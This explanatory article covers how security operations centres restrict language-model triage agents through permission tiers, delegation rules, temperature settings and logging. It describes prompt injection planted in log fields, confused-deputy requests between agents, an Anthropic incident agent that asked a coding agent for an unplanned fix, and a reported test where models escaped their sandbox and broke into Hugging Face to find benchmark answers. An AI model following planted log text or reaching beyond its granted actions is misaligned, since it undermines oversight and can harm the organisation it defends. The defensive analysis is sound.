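# How to restrict language model agents in security operations through permissions, deterministic outputs and logging

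## What security agents do and how they cause harm

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches an organisation's computers, accounts and networks for attacks and responds to the ones it finds. It spends most of its time on alerts, which are automatic notices that something may be wrong. Since about 2024, SOCs have begun to hand part of this work to agents, which are language models that work in steps and can call tools such as a log search or a firewall command. In May, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026), the National Security Agency and the cyber agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom released guidance on adopting agents with care. CISA's notice described agents as increasingly common in mission-critical environments.

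### From log entry to containment

Nearly every device and program in an organisation keeps a log, a running list of timestamped entries for logins, downloads, network connections and errors. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines an event as any observable occurrence that involves computing assets, such as a login attempt or a software update. An incident is an event that, without lawful authority, harms or is about to harm the secrecy, correctness or availability of information or systems, or that breaks the law or the organisation's security rules. The SOC's job is to find the few incidents among a very large number of events.

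A security information and event management system (SIEM) is software that does the first check of the logs. It collects them in one place, compares them with detection rules, and raises an alert when a rule matches. A rule might match when one machine contacts the same outside address at regular intervals for a whole day. Analysts can also use the SIEM to search the logs.

Even after this filtering, there are often tens of thousands of alerts a day, of which only a small fraction are real attacks, according to *CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025), which describes a design in which several agents triage alerts together. The paper cites one study of analysts with a false alert rate near 99% and industry reports with rates of 40 to 45%. Some of that spread may come from differences in what people count as false. *CORTEX* sorts the alerts that need no action into four groups: suspicious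 but expected behaviour, a flawed rule, bad data, and "undetermined", which means that the evidence was insufficient and the alert may still be a real attack.

Triage means deciding whether an alert can be closed or must go to an analyst. Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou worked as entry-level analysts in a university SOC and describe how people do triage in *Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps*, a February 2026 workshop paper. A tier-1 analyst claims an alert from the queue, reads its addresses, times and event type, looks up the outside address in reputation services, records the findings, and then closes the alert or passes it on. Tier-2 analysts, who have wider access to internal systems and know the network better, investigate what happened and choose the response. Much of the tier-1 judgement relied on rules of thumb and unwritten experience, which an agent lacks unless somebody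 writes them down.

If the attack is real, the next job is containment, which means stopping it from spreading. Nelson and colleagues suggest that organisations consider automating some of this, for example by having security software quarantine malware or move a compromised machine to an isolated network, while still letting staff choose containment actions manually. Automatic containment therefore does not depend on language models, but using one changes how the decision to contain is made.

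### From scripts to agents

Addington's *Bounded Autonomy in the SOC*, from the same workshop, divides the history of SOC automation into three generations. In the 2000s, analysts wrote scripts, which broke easily and ignored the state of the network. From about 2015, they built playbooks in products for security orchestration, automation and response (SOAR). A playbook is a fixed flowchart. For example, it might block an address and open a ticket if the reputation service rates the address as malicious. A playbook fails when an attack unfolds in a way its author didn't foresee, but unlike with an agent, anyone can read it and list in advance everything it could do.

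Agents, the third generation, choose their own steps, though the boundary between agents and playbooks is not sharp. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026), a survey, describes a SOAR system in which a language model reads playbooks written in ordinary prose and uses intermediate results to choose which branch to follow. In *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (2026), the models have some freedom to select actions and interpret the results, but they work within a more defined pipeline than a fully autonomous agent would. The agents in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) start from a single alert and search a live SIEM for evidence before deciding whether to escalate it.

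Underneath, all of these agents run some version of the same loop:

1. Ordinary software places the alert, the standing instructions and a list of available tools in the model's input.
2. The model writes out a tool call, such as a search for all traffic to one address.
3. The software runs the call and adds the result to the input.
4. The model reads the longer input and writes another call, or else finishes with a verdict or a request for an action.

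A careful design limits that request to a closed list. The model receives the instructions, the alert and the search results as text in a single input.

Banstola and colleagues publish a real run of their agent, which investigated an alert about an internal machine whose traffic with an outside address matched the signature of a known backdoor. The agent pulled the traffic logs and then queried a reputation service, where 17 of 95 scanning engines flagged the domain and none flagged the outside address. It searched a second log system for the machine's internal address, found the device's name in the address-assignment records, and looked up the owner in the staff directory. It reported that the machine was likely compromised and recommended containing it and blocking the domain or address. The agent's tools only looked up information, and an analyst reviewed its report.

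### A workstation and an unknown address

A similar but less certain case is a workstation in an accounts department that contacts the same unknown outside address every ten minutes, day and night. Malware often does this to check its operator's server for commands, a pattern analysts call beaconing. Update checkers and licence managers also do it, and the detection rule matches all of them.

The agent can close the alert, send it to an analyst, block the address at the firewall, or isolate the workstation by cutting it off from the network. If the agent closes an alert on real malware, the attacker stays in. If every alert from that attack is closed, no analyst sees it and the SOC misses the attack. Sending a harmless alert to an analyst takes a few minutes of work, which becomes a serious burden when it happens thousands of times a day. Blocking an address affects everyone in the organisation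 who uses it. Isolating a workstation stops one person's work, or much more if other systems depend on the machine. Both count as destructive actions because they cut off access, even though someone can undo them later.

### Four causes of harm

The same wrong isolation can happen in four different ways, and a restriction that prevents one may not prevent another.

#### Plain error

Suppose the unknown address belongs to a software maker and the workstation is only checking for updates. The agent takes the regular timing as proof of malware and blocks the address. Addington describes a similar scenario, in which a model invents a finding that a Microsoft update server is malicious and the resulting block cuts off patches for the whole enterprise.

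Banstola and colleagues saw a milder case on a real ticket. A rule had flagged a possible SQL injection, an attack that inserts database commands into a web request. Their agent judged the traffic malicious based on the rule's label and some reputation hits, and recommended isolating the machine and blocking the outside address. When the analyst told it to check the actual traffic, the request was for an ordinary picture file with "Reverse(1)" in its name, and the agent revised its verdict to a likely false positive.

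Agents can also miss real threats. *From Promise to Peril* (Abuadbba, Hicks and colleagues, 2025) points out that models lose track of earlier material in long inputs, so they may miss threats scattered through large volumes of harmless data. Six weeks of the workstation's connection records would be such a volume. Missed threats are also harder to notice, because staff will eventually complain if an agent blocks an update server, but nobody complains when it wrongly closes an alert.

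#### Text planted by an attacker

Clinton (2026), in *Zero risk isn't the job*, defines prompt injection as an attack in which the attacker hides instructions in content that the agent reads, and the agent follows the attacker instead of the user. Clinton is deputy chief information security officer at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

If the workstation does carry malware, the attacker controls what the outgoing requests contain, including the site name, the path, and the user agent, which is the string a program uses to identify itself. The attacker can use any of these fields to hold a fake note from the security team approving the traffic. The SIEM stores the note, and when the agent searches for evidence, it retrieves the note too and may close the alert because of it.

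According to *Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026), attackers can deliver planted text more easily through logs than through web pages and documents, the usual carriers. With a web page or document, the attacker has to place the text somewhere and rely on the user to retrieve it. With logs, the defender records the attacker's traffic by design, and a single request can carry both the attack and the text meant to hide it. The paper assumes an attacker who has no credentials or access to the internal network and needs to know only that a language model processes the logs somewhere downstream. The attack can cause harm even if the model cannot take any action, because a false "benign" label is enough to delay containment. Security teams cannot simply discard the fields that the attacker controls, because those fields hold much of the evidence.

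Attackers can also plant injections in the logs of an organisation's own applications. *LogJack* (Shah, 2026) notes that when a user's input causes an application error, the error message typically includes that input, so any ordinary user can get text into a log. In one of his examples, Clinton counts the production logs that an Anthropic agent reads as trusted content, because they lie inside the company's boundary and an injection would therefore take an insider or a compromised account. That reasoning holds only if no field in those logs copies text from outside, which a team would have to check field by field. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) is more cautious, and treats a tool's output as a route for attack even when the tool is trustworthy.

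An agent that confuses information with instructions can do damage even when no attacker is present. Shah remarks that an agent which executes every command it reads in a log is dangerous anyway. For example, an old incident report might record that a technician wiped the accounts workstation, and an agent that took the entry as an order would wipe it again. This error works by the same mechanism as an injection.

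#### Stale records

An agent can also cause harm by reasoning correctly from outdated records. Many networks assign each machine an internal address for a limited time. If the assignment records are out of date, the agent may isolate another employee's laptop while the infected workstation stays connected. The asset inventory may also list the infected workstation as a spare, although the accounts department began running payroll on it last month. In that case, the agent isolates the right machine but stops payroll.

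Addington's Agent-Lock system checks requested actions against asset and identity data. Addington lists outdated data of this kind among the general hazards of SOC work, which agents can amplify. A playbook would make the same mistake, but an analyst might happen to know about the payroll.

Attackers can falsify records too. In one of Addington's examples, the attacker changes a malicious file's timestamp to fall inside an approved update window. A filter that looks for planted instructions would not catch this, because the false timestamp contains no instruction.

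#### Going beyond the task

Clinton reports that Anthropic had built an agent to help run its incident response. The agent could read production logs, use the chat system and draft a document after an incident. In November 2025 the company moved it from Claude Opus 4 to Opus 4.5, changing only the model and leaving its tools, permissions and prompts the same. During an incident, the agent found the root cause before the human responder had arrived, then used the chat system to ask a second agent that could write code for a fix. Nobody had planned for this request, but a person reviewed the change before it reached production, so no harm followed.

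A triage agent could do the same with the workstation. Suppose the evidence of malware looks strong, but the agent has no access to the firewall. It can still post in a chat channel where an IT support agent takes requests to change network settings, so it asks for the workstation to be disconnected, and the IT support agent does it. The triage agent may be right about the malware, but nobody decided that it should be able to take the workstation offline.

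Anthropic's scheme divides the risks into misuse by users, misbehaviour by the model, and outside attackers, which puts error and overreach in the same category. They are worth separating because, according to the same document, less capable models are more likely to misread a situation, while more capable ones make fewer mistakes but are better at finding ways around restrictions that nobody thought to write down. A model upgrade may therefore reduce errors but increase overreach.

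### Which restriction reduces which harm

None of the usual restrictions deals with all four causes.

| Restriction | A harm it reduces | A harm it leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|
| Repeatable output | Errors that come and go by chance, so that the same alert is closed on one run and escalated on the next | An error that the model makes on every run |
| Limits on closing alerts | Missed attacks, whether from plain error or planted text | A wrong block or isolation |
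| Read limits | Planted text in sources the agent does not need | Planted text in the log fields that it must read as evidence |
| Write limits | Changes to systems outside the agent's task | A false "benign" verdict on real malware |
| Bars on destructive actions | Isolation of a machine that the records mark as vital | Isolation of a vital machine that stale records list as a spare |
| Logging | Repeated harm that goes on because nobody can trace what the agent read and did | The first wrong action, which happens before anyone reads the log |

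## Deciding which tasks and actions to delegate

Before a SOC can restrict an agent, the team has to list the tasks the agent will do, such as triaging beaconing alerts or containing infected workstations. Under each task, the list names every action involved, such as searching the SIEM, querying a reputation service, adding a note to the ticket, closing the alert, or blocking an address. The team then decides separately whether to delegate each action, because permission for "triage" as a whole would cover both searching logs, which at worst wastes a few seconds or exposes some data, and closing an alert, which can hide an attack.

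Many organisations have no such list. Zeltser (2026), in *The Security Autonomy Matrix*, cites a survey by SANS, a security training organisation, in which 41% of organisations used generative AI for security tasks under strict policy and 39% used it informally with no policy. Without a list, a team has to infer what its agents may do from tool settings, runbooks and the memory of whoever set up the agents.

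### Taking the inventory

Some tasks should not be delegated to an agent at all. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, written by six cyber agencies from five countries and released in May 2026, advises organisations to consider other solutions for repetitive work, including dropping low-value processes. For example, if a beaconing rule keeps flagging a known update server, correcting the rule removes those alerts. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre gave similar interim advice in August, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. It advised organisations to work out first how much autonomy the system needs and what could go wrong.

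For the remaining tasks, it helps to use Zeltser's distinction between authority, which is what the agent may do, and autonomy, which is how independently it may do it. An agent that can block addresses only after an analyst approves each block has the authority to block them but very little autonomy.

In a summary of the scheme published by SANS, Zeltser sorts actions into reading, writing, sending, spending and deleting. A mistaken read changes nothing but may expose data, sending a message cannot be undone, and a deletion may be permanent. Some SOC actions fit more than one class. For example, querying an outside reputation service reads data but also sends a third party the address the SOC is investigating.

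Each action then needs four entries.

- Can someone undo it, and how quickly?
- What is its blast radius, meaning the systems, people and data that one wrong action could harm?
- Who answers for it?
- When does the permission expire?

Zeltser's test is whether someone can reverse a mistake before the damage spreads, which includes the time it takes to notice the mistake. People often get the first entry wrong because they count only the time it takes to reverse the action. An analyst can reopen a closed alert with one click, but if the alert was real, nobody has a reason to reopen it until the attacker does something else that is detected. By this test, a wrong closure is harder to undo than a wrong firewall block, which people soon notice.

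A team can sometimes make an action safer to delegate by changing it. In Zeltser's example, an agent removes phishing messages from mailboxes. If it moves them to a recoverable quarantine instead of deleting them, an administrator can restore a legitimate message removed by mistake, so the agent can handle routine removals alone.

The name in the third entry depends partly on whose account the agent uses. Clinton describes two clear arrangements. The agent either has its own single-purpose service account or uses the credentials of an employee who is at the keyboard and accountable for the result. He warns against a mix of the two, where an agent uses a person's identity in systems that the person isn't watching. Clinton puts ticket triage agents among those that use service accounts. These accounts have no employee's name attached, so the team has to assign one.

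An expiry date forces someone to review the permission again. In one scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, an organisation reviews a procurement agent's broad access only when it deploys the agent, and an attacker later gains all of that access through a minor tool. Expiry also has to cover any helpers the agent has started. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes "orphaned instances", which keep running after someone shuts down the agent that supervised them.

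### Anthropic's four questions

Clinton's team at Anthropic reviews each proposed agent with four questions, which overlap with the inventory but apply to the agent as a whole.

1. What untrusted content does it take in? This means anything an attacker could plausibly write or alter, such as outside email or a public code repository.
2. What actions can it take, and on whose behalf? The answer includes running code and making outside network connections.
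3. What is the blast radius if the agent goes against its owners' intent? Clinton multiplies scope by severity, so that one exposed file counts for less than a whole organisation's.
4. What can staff see? They need to be able to tell the agent's actions from a user's, preferably in the SIEM.

The answers feed a rule that Clinton calls least agency: grant the narrowest capability that still completes the task.

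Clinton's example is the company's incident-response agent. He counts internal logs and messages as trusted, so by his account the agent read no untrusted content. It could read production logs, which contained no personal data, but it could write only new documents and messages in the company's Slack. It couldn't edit or delete anything, change permissions or contact outside systems. The worst outcome the team could think of was some mildly sensitive log lines ending up in an incident channel that was already locked down. The SIEM logged every action, so staff expected to notice anything odd within minutes.

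Clinton adds that if an agent takes in nothing untrusted, its agent-specific risk is near zero and the company should move quickly. A SOC cannot use this shortcut because its logs contain text written by attackers. The shortcut is also doubtful in general because it assumes that trouble comes from outside, which was not the case with this agent.

### The request for a fix

After the incident that followed the November 2025 model upgrade, staff read the agent's reasoning in the logs. The agent had noted that it had done what people had asked and that the human responder was not there, and it had considered fixing the problem itself. It could not change code, so it turned to a coding agent on Slack that could.

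The agent had this power before the upgrade. Because the coding agent took requests over Slack, permission to post there included a way to get code written, though the older model had never used it. The answer to the question about actions was therefore already incomplete. Clinton draws a similar lesson, which is to limit access and actions rather than rely on what you believe the current model can't do.

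Clinton also concludes that controls work even on an unpredictable agent, since a person still had to review the code. One incident is weak evidence for that. The control that worked was the review, which applied to the coding agent's changes regardless of who had asked for them. If the coding agent had been free to deploy a bad change, none of the limits on the incident-response agent would have stopped it. Clinton's revised worst case was an uploaded code change that contained a production log line. Anthropic has since made such requests between agents a regular part of its incident response, with people monitoring them.

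### Counting what other agents will do

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes the general pattern, known in computer security as the confused deputy. An agent that lacks a permission asks an agent that has it, and the second agent treats the request as legitimate. In a variant, the first agent configures and launches a new agent to do the job. Both can happen without an attacker, but attackers can also exploit them. In the procurement scenario, the attacker sends crafted requests to the trusted agent, and the audit logs look normal because the trusted agent acts under its own identity.

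So the inventory has to include what an agent can get others to do. A team can work this out mechanically:

1. List every place where the agent can write, such as chat channels, ticket fields and shared files.
2. For each place, find every agent, script or playbook that reads it and acts on what it finds.
3. Add the actions of those programs to the first agent's list.
4. Repeat the search for each newly added program until no new actions appear.

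For the triage agent in the workstation example, the search would find the IT support agent that takes requests by chat and can disconnect machines. It might also find an old playbook that blocks any address labeled malicious in a ticket. In that case, a triage agent with permission to edit the label could block addresses without involving a second language model.

The team can then accept the longer list and grant permissions accordingly, or it can stop the second agent from lending its powers. *Agent-ZTA*, a paper on delegation between agents, writes out the standard rule for the latter. If authority passes along a chain of k handovers, and C₁ to Cₖ are the sets of actions that each handover allows, the authority D that arrives at the end must satisfy

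D ⊆ C₁ ∩ C₂ ∩ … ∩ Cₖ

The last agent may do only what every handover allowed. Suppose the SOC manager lets the triage agent search logs and write ticket notes, and the triage agent passes a job to the IT support agent. On that job, the IT support agent may search logs and write notes but may not disconnect anything, although it can do so when working for a member of the IT staff. *Agent-ZTA* (2026) adds that D is only an upper limit. A valid credential does not show that the agent may use all of D at every later moment.

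Applied strictly at Anthropic, the rule would have made the coding agent refuse, and a useful fix would have waited for the responder. The rule is also hard to apply in a chat channel, where a message normally carries no record of the sender's authority. Without it, permissions tend to become broader, harder to attribute or longer-lasting than the original grant by the time a request reaches the final tool, which *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) calls "authority drift". *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) would require cryptographic proof at every handover that the authority goes back to a human grant. Few SOCs will want to build that for a first deployment. An easier start is to have the IT support agent accept requests to disconnect machines only from authenticated people.

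### Tiers of authority

Once the actions are listed, most schemes sort them into tiers by how much human involvement each one needs. The schemes differ in the criteria they use to assign tiers.

In *SENTINEL-RL* (Vallabhaneni, Cagwin and Wild, 2026), a separately trained policy chooses the investigative steps, and a language model explains the results to analysts. The system sorts actions into three tiers. Tier 1 covers read-only work, such as pulling logs, which runs automatically. Tier 2 covers reversible containment, such as quarantining an inbox, which runs after a second language model has checked the reasoning. Tier 3 covers irreversible, high-stakes steps, which an analyst must approve. The system must also supply a rollback script for every action it proposes.

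The paper sensibly puts disconnecting a machine in tier 3, because although someone can reconnect it in minutes, the work lost in the meantime does not come back. However, the paper elsewhere requires human approval for any infrastructure or configuration change, so it is unclear how much of tier 2 can run without approval. The experiments measured data loading, detection accuracy and speed, and did not test the tiers. They do give a reason for caution about automatic containment, because the policy had a precision of 0.91 on held-out data, meaning about one in eleven of its attack verdicts was wrong.

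*AgentSOC* (2026), another design for SOC automation, sorts playbooks by projected business impact instead. High-impact playbooks go to analysts, and the rest proceed to automatic execution, starting with a dry run. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey of agents that run computer networks, reserves its low-risk group for actions with well-tested rollback paths. That is stricter than accepting a rollback script that the system has just generated and nobody has run.

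Zeltser's summary for SANS weighs blast radius against speed of reversal, and sets one of five levels for each kind of action:

- Manual: a person does all the work.
- Advisory: the agent recommends and a person acts.
- Supervised: the agent acts once a person has approved.
- Conditional: the agent acts alone within set limits, and a person handles the exceptions.
- Independent: the agent acts alone and a person audits afterwards.

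The largest step is from Supervised to Conditional, the first level at which the agent acts without approval for each action. Approval takes time, and people disagree about whether defenders can tolerate the delay.

This scheme is the most useful of the four for a SOC, mainly because it doesn't treat "reversible" as a yes-or-no property. The full matrix has one row per workflow. Each row records the autonomy levels, the accountable person, the point where a person can step in, the harm that remains possible, and the events or date that reopen the decision.

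### The workstation, action by action

The table below applies Zeltser's levels to the accounts workstation. The levels, names and periods are examples for a SOC deploying its first agent.

| Action | Can someone undo it? | Blast radius | Starting level | Who answers | Expires after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search the SIEM for the workstation's traffic | Nothing to undo unless data leaks | The logs the agent can search | Independent | SOC manager | 6 months |
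| Look up the address in an outside reputation service | No, the service has seen the query | Reveals what the SOC is investigating | Conditional: addresses only | SOC manager | 6 months |
| Add a free-text note to the ticket | Yes, in seconds | One ticket, and whoever relies on the note | Independent | SOC manager | 6 months |
| Send the alert to an analyst | Yes, at the cost of a few minutes' work | The analysts' queue | Independent | SOC manager | 6 months |
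| Close the alert | Only once somebody notices | Everything an attacker can reach from the workstation | Advisory | Tier-2 lead | 3 months |
| Block the address | Yes, in minutes | Everyone in the organisation who uses it | Supervised | Network manager | 1 month |
| Isolate the workstation | Yes, but lost work stays lost | One employee, or payroll if the inventory is out of date | Supervised | Incident response lead | 1 month |
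| Ask the IT support agent to disconnect it | Same as isolation | Any machine the IT support agent can disconnect | Manual | Head of IT support | No permission given |
| Wipe the workstation | No | All its data, including evidence of the attack | Manual | Incident response lead | No permission given |

Closing an alert gets a stricter level here than isolating a machine because staff notice a wrong isolation much sooner than a wrongly closed alert. This restriction limits how much time the agent can save, since analysts spend much of their time closing harmless alerts. A SOC that wants the agent to save substantial time will have to loosen it before the other restrictions, and will need good conditions for doing so.

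### Starting with low-risk tasks

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, this excludes most of the work a SOC would want an agent to do, because security logs are sensitive and a missed attack is not a low risk. The guidance's scenarios cover areas such as procurement, customer support and software updates, but not alert triage.

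In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) published advice that is easier to apply. It was prompted by an OpenAI test run with the usual deployment safeguards deliberately turned off. Models exploited an unknown software flaw to leave their test environment, then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to find the solution to their benchmark task. The directorate still expects agents to help defenders greatly. It recommends starting with clearly defined, lower-risk uses and widening autonomy, privileges and scope as assurance matures. For a SOC, the first four rows of the table are the natural place to begin.

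In the May guidance, the agencies advise organisations to classify each action by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility, and to require human approval before any with high impact. The people who design or operate the system, not the agent, should decide when approval is necessary. This matters particularly in a SOC, because an agent that rates the risk of its own requests could take the rating from text that an attacker planted in a log. The agencies also want organisations to separate the roles of agents that read and agents that act, and to ban agents from changing their own privileges. Operators should be ready to take back an agent's autonomy when something fails. The agencies offer no measurements of how much harm any of these steps prevents.

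Widening an agent's permissions calls for some evidence. Clinton's team enables a new agent for a small group, monitors its records and then expands access. Zeltser would start an agent at the Supervised level, for example, and promote it based on its track record, with a written condition for demotion, such as removing two legitimate messages in a quarter. A change of model means reconsidering the decision, because the track record comes from the old model.

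It also takes a longer record than most people would guess to show that an agent's error rate is low. If analysts have approved 60 blocks and found no mistakes, the true error rate could still be nearly 5% (at 95% confidence, assuming the cases are independent and alike). At 20 blocks a day, that would be about one wrong block a day.

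## Making the same alert get the same verdict

An agent's track record is useful only if its past behaviour predicts its future behaviour, but a language model may return different verdicts on the same input. An agent might send the beaconing alert from the accounts workstation to an analyst on one run and close it on the next.

If an agent gives the same alert different verdicts, two employees whose machines raise that alert get different treatment, which is hard to defend if one of them loses a day's work. An investigator trying to learn why the agent closed an alert before a breach can't reproduce the decision. An engineer who corrects the agent's instructions can't tell whether the correction or chance changed the verdict. Regression tests, in which a team reruns stored alerts after every change and looks for verdicts that differ, raise false alarms because some verdicts differ by chance.

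The usual measure is run-to-run agreement, the share of cases that get the same verdict on every run of the same input. If an agent searches a live SIEM, its input changes between runs because the same search returns different records an hour later. To measure the model's own variation, a team has to record the search results once and use them in every run.

### How temperature works

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Software then turns the logits into probabilities with the softmax formula:

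P(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, the sum runs over all tokens, and T is the temperature. The software draws the next token at random according to these probabilities. Suppose the next token is the verdict on the workstation, and the only tokens with a realistic chance are "benign" with a logit of 3.0, "malicious" with 2.5 and "unsure" with 1.0.

| Temperature | "benign" | "malicious" | "unsure" |
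|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 57.4% | 34.8% | 7.8% |
| 0.5 | 72.1% | 26.5% | 1.3% |
| 0.1 | 99.3% | 0.7% | under 0.001% |
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

At temperature 1, the agent would call the alert malicious on about one run in three. At temperature 0, the formula would divide by zero, so the software picks the token with the highest logit instead of sampling, which is known as greedy decoding. The logits are still fairly close, so the model is no more certain than before, but you can no longer see that uncertainty in the output.

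Lower temperatures make outputs steadier, but in two studies even temperature 0 did not make them perfectly repeatable. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) measured how often models switch between refusing a harmful request and complying with it. For Llama 3.1 8B, the rate fell from 23.6% at temperature 1 to 5.1% at temperature 0. In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026), a model graded the same 30 responses five times at each of three temperatures. The average standard deviation of its scores was 1.01 at temperature 1, 0.59 at 0.5 and 0.07 at 0.

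The tool also has to send the temperature setting to the model. *Necessary but Not Sufficient* (Tamba, 2026) examined an open-source tool from Japan's AI safety institute that uses a language model to grade answers as pass or fail. The tool never set a temperature, so the provider applied its default of 1.0, and on borderline items up to about half of the grades disagreed over 20 runs. Setting the temperature to 0 helped, but the grades for one or two of seven borderline items still changed, even when Tamba restricted the model to the single most likely token.

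### Why verdicts change at temperature zero

Computers store logits with a limited number of digits and round as they add, so the order of the additions can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits, and the logit for "benign" is the sum of 10.0 and four terms of 0.04. If the machine adds the small terms to 10.0 one at a time, each addition gives 10.04, which rounds back to 10.0. If it adds the small terms together first, it gets 0.16, and the total of 10.16 rounds to 10.2. If the logit for "malicious" is 10.1 in both cases, greedy decoding picks "malicious" with the first order and "benign" with the second.

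Real models sum thousands of products in binary and their rounding errors are much smaller, but those errors can still reverse the order of two nearly equal scores in the same way.

The order of the additions changes mostly because of other people's traffic. A server groups requests that arrive together into a batch, and the GPU programs that do the arithmetic, called kernels, split up their sums differently for different batch sizes. Horace He describes this in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post on *Connectionism*, the research blog of the AI company Thinking Machines. In the passages that Willison (2025) quotes, He argues that outputs differ mainly because the load on the server, and with it the batch size, keeps changing. He rejects the common explanation that parallel processors finish in an unpredictable order, arguing that a typical pass through the model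 usually contains no additions whose order depends on which processor finishes first. The same alert could therefore be labelled "malicious" at three in the morning and "benign" at ten, when the provider is busy.

Besides varying the batch size, a server may split a long prompt into chunks of different sizes or reuse stored results from an earlier request that began with the same text, as *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) points out. Reuse suits a triage agent because all its requests begin with the same standing instructions. *Vosti* tested vLLM, an open-source program for serving models, in its default mode with Llama 3.1 8B. The logits with and without reuse were identical to the last bit in only 3 of 14 comparisons.

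In mixture-of-experts models, near-ties can also flip when a router scores the model's many sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token to the top few. If two experts score almost equally, a rounding difference can send the token to a different one, which changes the later arithmetic by far more than the original rounding error. Some implementations also cap how many tokens an expert takes from one batch, so another customer's tokens can displace the SOC's.

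Providers can also change the model or the software around it without telling anyone. *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (2026) reports results from repeated runs on two days. For Gemini 3.8 Flash on one access route, the full output differed in about 1% of comparisons between runs on the same day and 15.5% between runs on different days, but the assigned label stayed the same throughout.

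A flipped token does more damage when it comes early. Suppose the agent reasons before its verdict and has written "The regular ten-minute interval suggests", with "malware" and "software" almost tied as the next word. Each later token depends on everything before it, so the run that picks "software" goes on to look for an update checker, while the other looks for a command server. By the end, the verdict may no longer be a close call in either run. In *the hidden math bug that makes ai unpredictable*, msuiche describes a Thinking Machines experiment in which the outputs matched for 102 tokens before they diverged.

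Longer reasoning is therefore more likely to include a flip. If each token had a one in 10,000 chance of flipping, a 50-token answer would change on 0.5% of runs and a 2,000-token answer on 18%, although many of those changes would not affect the verdict.

### How much verdicts vary in practice

The two studies closest to security operations appear to contradict each other.

*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) tested three hosted models (claude-opus-5, deepseek-v4.1-flash and gpt-6-astra) on 150 requests to perform an action on a computer. The models had to decide whether to execute the action, ask for approval or refuse. Jing ran each request five times with the temperature set to 0. Depending on the model, only 48.7% to 71.3% of the requests got the same decision all five times.

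Canale's *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) tested alert triage in a simulated company modelled on Google's published infrastructure. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small hosted model, triaged 169 alerts twice at temperature 0 and gave the same verdict on all of them. Gemini 4, a larger model run with a low level of reasoning, was not deterministic at temperature 0, though Canale gives no agreement rate. An even smaller model that Canale trained and ran locally changed one of 83 verdicts on a second batched run.

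Part of the gap arises because five runs have more chances to disagree than two. If there were only two possible decisions, Jing's figures would correspond to between 73% and 88% agreement on a single repeat, still well below 100%. The exact figure depends on how evenly the instability was spread across cases.

The task also affects consistency. Jing's instructions told the models to seek approval for anything dangerous but left them to decide what that covered, which probably produced many borderline cases. It is also doubtful that all three models applied the temperature setting. According to Tamba, Anthropic had already removed it from Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, which came before the Claude model that Jing used. Canale's result of zero changes in 169 alerts comes from one repeat of one model and is compatible with a true rate of up to 1.8% (at 95% confidence).

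Results from other fields vary. In *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash sorted emergency patients by urgency at temperature 0, and repeating the run changed 2 of 499 verdicts, each by one level. In the medical device study, consistency depended on whether full outputs or only labels were compared. On one access route, Gemini 3.6 Flash changed its full output in about half of all comparisons but its label in only about 1%. Gemini 3.8 Flash changed its label in 2 to 4% of comparisons with a low level of reasoning switched on, on a route where it otherwise gave identical outputs.

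*MARS* (2026) describes a malware analysis system in which a language model makes claims about a suspicious program and fixed rules turn those claims into a verdict. Over ten runs, the share of programs that got the same verdict every time ranged from 36.7% to 93.1%, depending on the configuration. The fixed rules did not make the system repeatable, because the model's claims changed between runs.

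Messina and Scotta (2026), in *Introducing Background Temperature to Characterise Hidden Randomness in Large Language Models*, propose measuring this hidden variation with a single number. They ask a hosted model the same questions many times at temperature 0 and measure how often the answers match. Then they find the temperature at which a stable local reference model varies by the same amount, and call it the hosted model's background temperature. For gpt-4.1-nano, two reference models gave estimates of 0.05 and 0.10, averaging 0.075. The estimates for grok-3-mini and gemini-2.0-flash were 0.015 and 0.065, while claude-sonnet-4 gave identical answers every time and scored 0.

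All four are old models, and the answers were at most 32 tokens long, too short for much divergence. The number also depends too heavily on the reference model to be of much use for setting a threshold. The idea does help explain why a near-tie is fragile. In the example with logits of 3.0 and 2.5, a temperature of 0.075 would give "malicious" about a 0.1% chance, but if the logits were only 0.05 apart, the chance would be 34%.

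Messina and Scotta cite work by Atil and colleagues, first published in 2024, that measured accuracy differences of up to 15% between runs under supposedly deterministic settings. The recent studies add a rough pattern in which short labels from small models with little reasoning seem to change rarely, while judgement calls by reasoning models can change often. This evidence is too thin to tell a SOC how often its own agent's verdicts will change, so the SOC has to measure that itself.

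### What each remedy costs

#### Fixing the settings and the version

The easiest step is to explicitly set the temperature to 0 on models that accept it (Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 do not). Canale sent this setting to Gemini 4, and Jing sent it to claude-opus-5 and gpt-6-astra. Their calls succeeded, but the setting may not have taken effect, because a service can silently ignore a parameter that the model doesn't support. A team can check by sending an open-ended prompt 20 times at temperature 0 and 20 times at 1. If the answers vary as much at 0 as at 1, the setting has no effect.

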